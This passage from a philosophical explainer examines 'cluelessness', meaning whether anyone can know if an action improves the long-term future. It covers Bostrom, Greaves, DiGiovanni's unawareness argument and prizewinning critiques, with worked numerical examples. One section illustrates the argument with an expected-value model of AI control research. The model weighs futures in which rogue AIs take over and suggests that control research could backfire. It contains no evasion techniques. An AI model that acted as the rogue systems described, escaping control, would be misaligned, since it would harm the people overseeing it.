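Bostrom suggests that such reversals are less common in private life because billions of people have already tried to stay healthy or raise a family and have seen what works. Nobody has comparable experience of improving the whole future. Bostrom imagines an administrator who sets up a mailing list that makes Oxford's computer science department slightly more efficient. If the list's main effect is to bring AI sooner, even this small improvement might make the world worse in expectation.

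We can estimate how quickly confidence should fall as the ladder gets longer. Suppose a policy certainly looks good on everything known today, but each further consideration has an independent 20% chance of reversing its sign. After n more considerations, the chance that today's sign is still right is

1/2 + 1/2 × 0.6^n.

The chance that the policy still comes out as helpful is 80% after one further consideration, 68% after two, 61% after three and 54% after five. If the policy gains 10 when it helps and loses 20 when it harms, someone who expects three more considerations of this kind should reject it. This assumes that doing nothing is worth 0, but doing nothing may have undiscovered consequences too.

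Bostrom offers some partial remedies:

- Avoid hasty actions, especially ones that nobody can undo.
- Pay for more analysis to find the missing considerations.
- Assume that a new argument changes expected values less than it first seems to, because others may follow.
- Give several moral theories a say, as if each had seats in a parliament in proportion to its probability.
- Give more weight to near-term and personal aims while the larger question is unstable.
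- Help civilisation become wiser in how it uses its powers, rather than simply more powerful.

The third remedy fits the calculation above. The first is less reliable, because waiting can also close off choices. All six assume that we can estimate, at least roughly, how many considerations are missing and which way they might point. More recent critics deny that we can.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

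In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about the consequences of an action. Suppose a minister leaves home a minute late. The delay slightly changes the traffic, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but leaving on time might equally have produced one. The minister has no reason to expect either choice to turn out worse, so these possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

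In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons to expect the unforeseen effects to favour one option, real reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Chip controls might be an example, since in the long run they could give the leading country time to make AI safe or create a hostile rival that it can no longer influence. Treating the two outcomes as equally likely seems reasonable in the minister's case, but here it would be a guess.

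### The argument from unawareness

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that everyone who tries to improve the world impartially is in this second position. An impartial altruist counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarises the argument in three premises:

1. The normative premise says that preferring one action to another on impartial grounds requires a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
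2. The conceptual premise says that if we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect that either action would come out ahead, or that they would tie.
3. The empirical premise says that we do understand them too coarsely, for any pair of actions.

Impartial altruism therefore gives no reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni thinks people still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

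"Unawareness" covers both outcomes nobody has thought of and outcomes we can describe only vaguely. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" could describe futures of very different value. The possibilities we have thought of are also a biased sample, because they depend on what we find interesting and whom we talk to.

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) therefore replaces a single expected value with a range of values, one for each set of probabilities that the evidence allows. One strategy is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every set. Suppose the first strategy's expected value minus the second's ranges from −5 to +8. Neither is better, but they aren't equal. If they were, adding a benefit of 1 to the first would make it better. Instead, the range becomes −4 to +9, which still includes zero.

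DiGiovanni illustrates this with AI control, which means safeguards that limit what an AI system can do even if it has harmful goals. The model sorts the future into four kinds, depending on whether space is colonised by rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans, or something else happens. In one version, control research makes the rogue future 2 percentage points less likely. It makes the benevolent future 1 point more likely, the malevolent one 0.1 points and "something else" 0.9 points. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research is worth

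−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

The table shows how changing an assumption reverses the sign in this version and two others.

| What changes | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| The benevolent future is worth 0.2 instead of 2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Control research makes a rogue future more likely instead of less, for instance by making AI companies complacent | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
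| Only a fifth of the prevented takeovers lead to a benevolent future, instead of all of them | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

In the first row, the sign changes when the benevolent future is worth about 1.4, twice as much as the rogue one, because only half of the prevented takeovers lead to the benevolent future. DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The example shows that the sign can flip within these ranges, but not that the ranges have to be so wide, and several critics think they don't.

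In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, published critiques of the argument that had been entered in a competition. The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges gave $2,500 to the winner but withheld a prize of up to $50,000, because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, and another, Jesse Clifton, had supplied key points of the original argument, so their verdict is weak evidence that the argument holds.

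### Acting on a best guess

The most common reply is an objection to the second premise: we have to choose something, so we might as well act on our best guess. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason to prefer either option. A precise guess would also be arbitrary, since the evidence doesn't favour it over many other numbers.

One critic, Lewis, points out that skilled forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and thinks that similar guesses about which actions do good should be better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about the whole future track the truth. They might track our biases instead, and it's unclear how to weigh those two possibilities. The forecasting record supports DiGiovanni. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal in mathematics about ten years later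 than it did, and a later panel greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. If forecasts can be that wrong over a few years on questions with clear answers, success at geopolitical forecasting is weak evidence that people can predict which actions do good over the next million years.

Others, including the philosopher William MacAskill, say that unforeseen harms and benefits cancel out in expectation. That argument works for the minister who leaves home late. DiGiovanni objects that it fails once we discover a new danger, because the discovery is also evidence about what else we have missed. A commenter suggested adjusting the estimate in the direction the discovery indicates, but DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions at once.

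Another objection is that we make good decisions in everyday life despite being unaware of some consequences. DiGiovanni answers that ignorance matters only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This threshold is reasonable, and an analyst can apply it the same way as the test for a crux.

### Must every estimate agree?

Two of the prizewinning essays accept ranges but reject what DiGiovanni infers from them. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding (2026) objects to the rule that one option is better than another only if it does better under every set of probabilities the evidence allows. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.8 in the running example. Ana and Ben's hedge is worth 7p − 3, which ranges from −0.2 to +2.6, so under DiGiovanni's rule it is incomparable with doing nothing. If the range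 started at 0.43, the hedge would be better than doing nothing. Vinding thinks it implausible that so much should depend on where someone draws an arbitrary boundary.

Vinding prefers to treat justification as a matter of degree. One proposed measure divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Comparing the hedge with doing nothing gives 1.2 / 1.4 = 0.86, which strongly favours the hedge. Acting in full ranges from −8 to +4, so its score against doing nothing is −2 / 6 = −0.33, which mildly favours doing nothing. Clifton replied that in practice the boundaries of the ranges are so vague that even the degree may be impossible to state. This is a serious problem for judgements about the far future, but less so for Ana and Ben, who can at least say that 0.4 is plausible and 0.1 is not.

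In the winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) argues that some preferences are justified even under DiGiovanni's rule. Suppose a compromise gains 4 if the crux is true and loses 9 if it is false. Neither acting in full nor doing nothing beats the compromise at every probability. But a lottery with a 42% chance of acting in full and a 58% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of +4.2 if the crux is true and −8.4 if it is false, which is better in both cases. So we have a reason to prefer the lottery, whatever the probability of the crux. Thornley argues that the same reasoning rules out many real actions.

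Clifton found this clever but unconvincing, because an option can pass the test by being best under one set of probabilities and still look terrible under others. Clifton's example is an employee of a relatively responsible AI company, for whom staying might be best on one view and leaving to campaign for a pause best on another. Also, once the lottery has picked an option, the person is left with one that was not clearly better than the compromise. The essay does refute the claim that no preference is ever justified, if a rational person should prefer such lotteries, but it leaves most hard choices open.

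### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Bracketing, which Clifton has developed, means setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. If a donation clearly saves lives this year but its effects over the next thousand years are impossible to assess, the donor decides based on the lives saved. This rejects the first premise, since the donor no longer claims that the donation is better when all its effects are counted.

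The difficulty is deciding which effects to group together. Suppose Xavier certainly loses 1 under a policy. In addition, either Yara gains 14 and Zane loses 10, or Zane gains 14 and Yara loses 10, and nobody can say how likely either case is. If we consider each person separately, the only clear verdict is that the policy is bad for Xavier, which counts against it. If we add everyone together, the total is +3 in both cases, so the policy looks good.

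Another prizewinning essay, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends considering each person separately, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individuals. DiGiovanni found this approach more plausible after reading the essay, but doubts that the approach gives useful advice, because a donation to prevent malaria would be good for some people in the far future and bad for others. Another judge, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, questioned how to identify the same person across different futures.

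It usually makes more sense for a government to add up the effects on everyone. Otherwise it would have to reject a programme certain to do more good than harm just because it couldn't predict who would benefit.

### Do we have to weigh everything?

Some critics reject the first premise because they find its conclusion absurd. In Tremlett's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a discussion thread, one commenter argued that donating $100 to a shrimp welfare charity is surely better than torturing friends and family. DiGiovanni agrees that we should donate, all things considered, but says the reason can't be the donation's total effect on the cosmos, because we don't know that total.

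This reply is coherent, but it makes the argument less threatening. If we already have decisive reasons not to torture anyone, we can reject torture without adding up the consequences. The reply is less help to someone choosing between academic philosophy and AI safety. DiGiovanni says that trying to prevent AI misalignment looks clearly better to him only if an impartial comparison of the consequences favours it.

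Thornley offered a case designed to remove the distant effects. Someone is trapped in a box with a puppy, and the box will certainly implode in ten seconds. DiGiovanni accepted that impartial altruism could favour not kicking the puppy here, but couldn't think of a real situation like it. He answered "I think no" when asked whether any action he had ever taken was better than an alternative on impartial grounds.

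### Is the range really so wide?

The third premise is the hardest to test. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable set of beliefs would make work on AI risk almost worthless in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire. Each side relies partly on intuition about dangers nobody has discovered yet.

In the forum discussion, Matt Wahl compared giving 10% of his income to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, with spending it on a holiday. Money does more good for someone poorer, so the gift seems clearly better. Wahl could imagine ways for it to backfire, such as economic growth destabilizing the world and leading to a war, but didn't find them likely enough to matter. He admitted he had no good justification for ruling them out.

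If a gift changed the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, the expected effect would be about eight lives saved or lost among people alive today. Most individual donations save fewer. To show that the gift is better for the whole future, Wahl would need to know that such tiny effects cancel out or favour the gift. The narrower claim that it is better for the people who receive the money is much easier to defend.

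Another commenter, K. Kirdan, found it strange that even learning more about the problem should be no better than acting at random. DiGiovanni has argued that more reflection might lead people to do something worse than they otherwise would have. That is possible, but learning helps in so many fields that this possibility seems a weak reason to treat its value as completely unknown. DiGiovanni accepts that with far more evidence and better theories, we might compare some actions.

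What someone should do depends partly on which premise they reject. Someone who accepts bracketing should probably work on near-term problems. Someone who trusts best guesses should look for as many distant considerations as possible and include them all. Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's standards but thinks learning meets them should save money and do research.

### A government with a narrower aim

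Governments rarely try to improve the whole future of the universe. A government might aim to prevent any human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people in the next ten years. Effects a thousand years away are not part of that aim, so the government can ignore them without showing that they cancel out.

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't apply to such aims if the people pursuing them understand how a measure works and have seen similar measures succeed. Safeguards against engineered viruses meet the first condition fairly well. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that, if AI helped half of non-experts make influenza, the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. If those annual risks held for ten years, the safeguards would cut the chance of at least one epidemic from about 12% to 4%. They would still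 help even if the experts had overestimated the reduction fivefold. To argue that the sign reverses, a critic would have to explain how the safeguards could cause more epidemics than they prevent, and officials could investigate that claim.

A near deadline doesn't by itself make a policy's effects predictable. A government that wants its own companies to build superintelligence first may expect the race to end within ten years, but nobody has controlled such a system before or knows how a losing rival would react. Chip controls are somewhere in between. Analysts can measure the factories, machines and sales that determine how the controls affect China's computing power over five years, but they can't measure much of what determines how the controls affect the chance of a safe transition to superintelligence.

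Narrowing an aim can also hide a foreseeable harm, as counting only deaths hid disability in the old steroid trials. A government that counted only epidemics starting at home might drive dangerous research to countries with weaker rules. It could foresee that shift within the decade, so its aim should also cover epidemics that start abroad.
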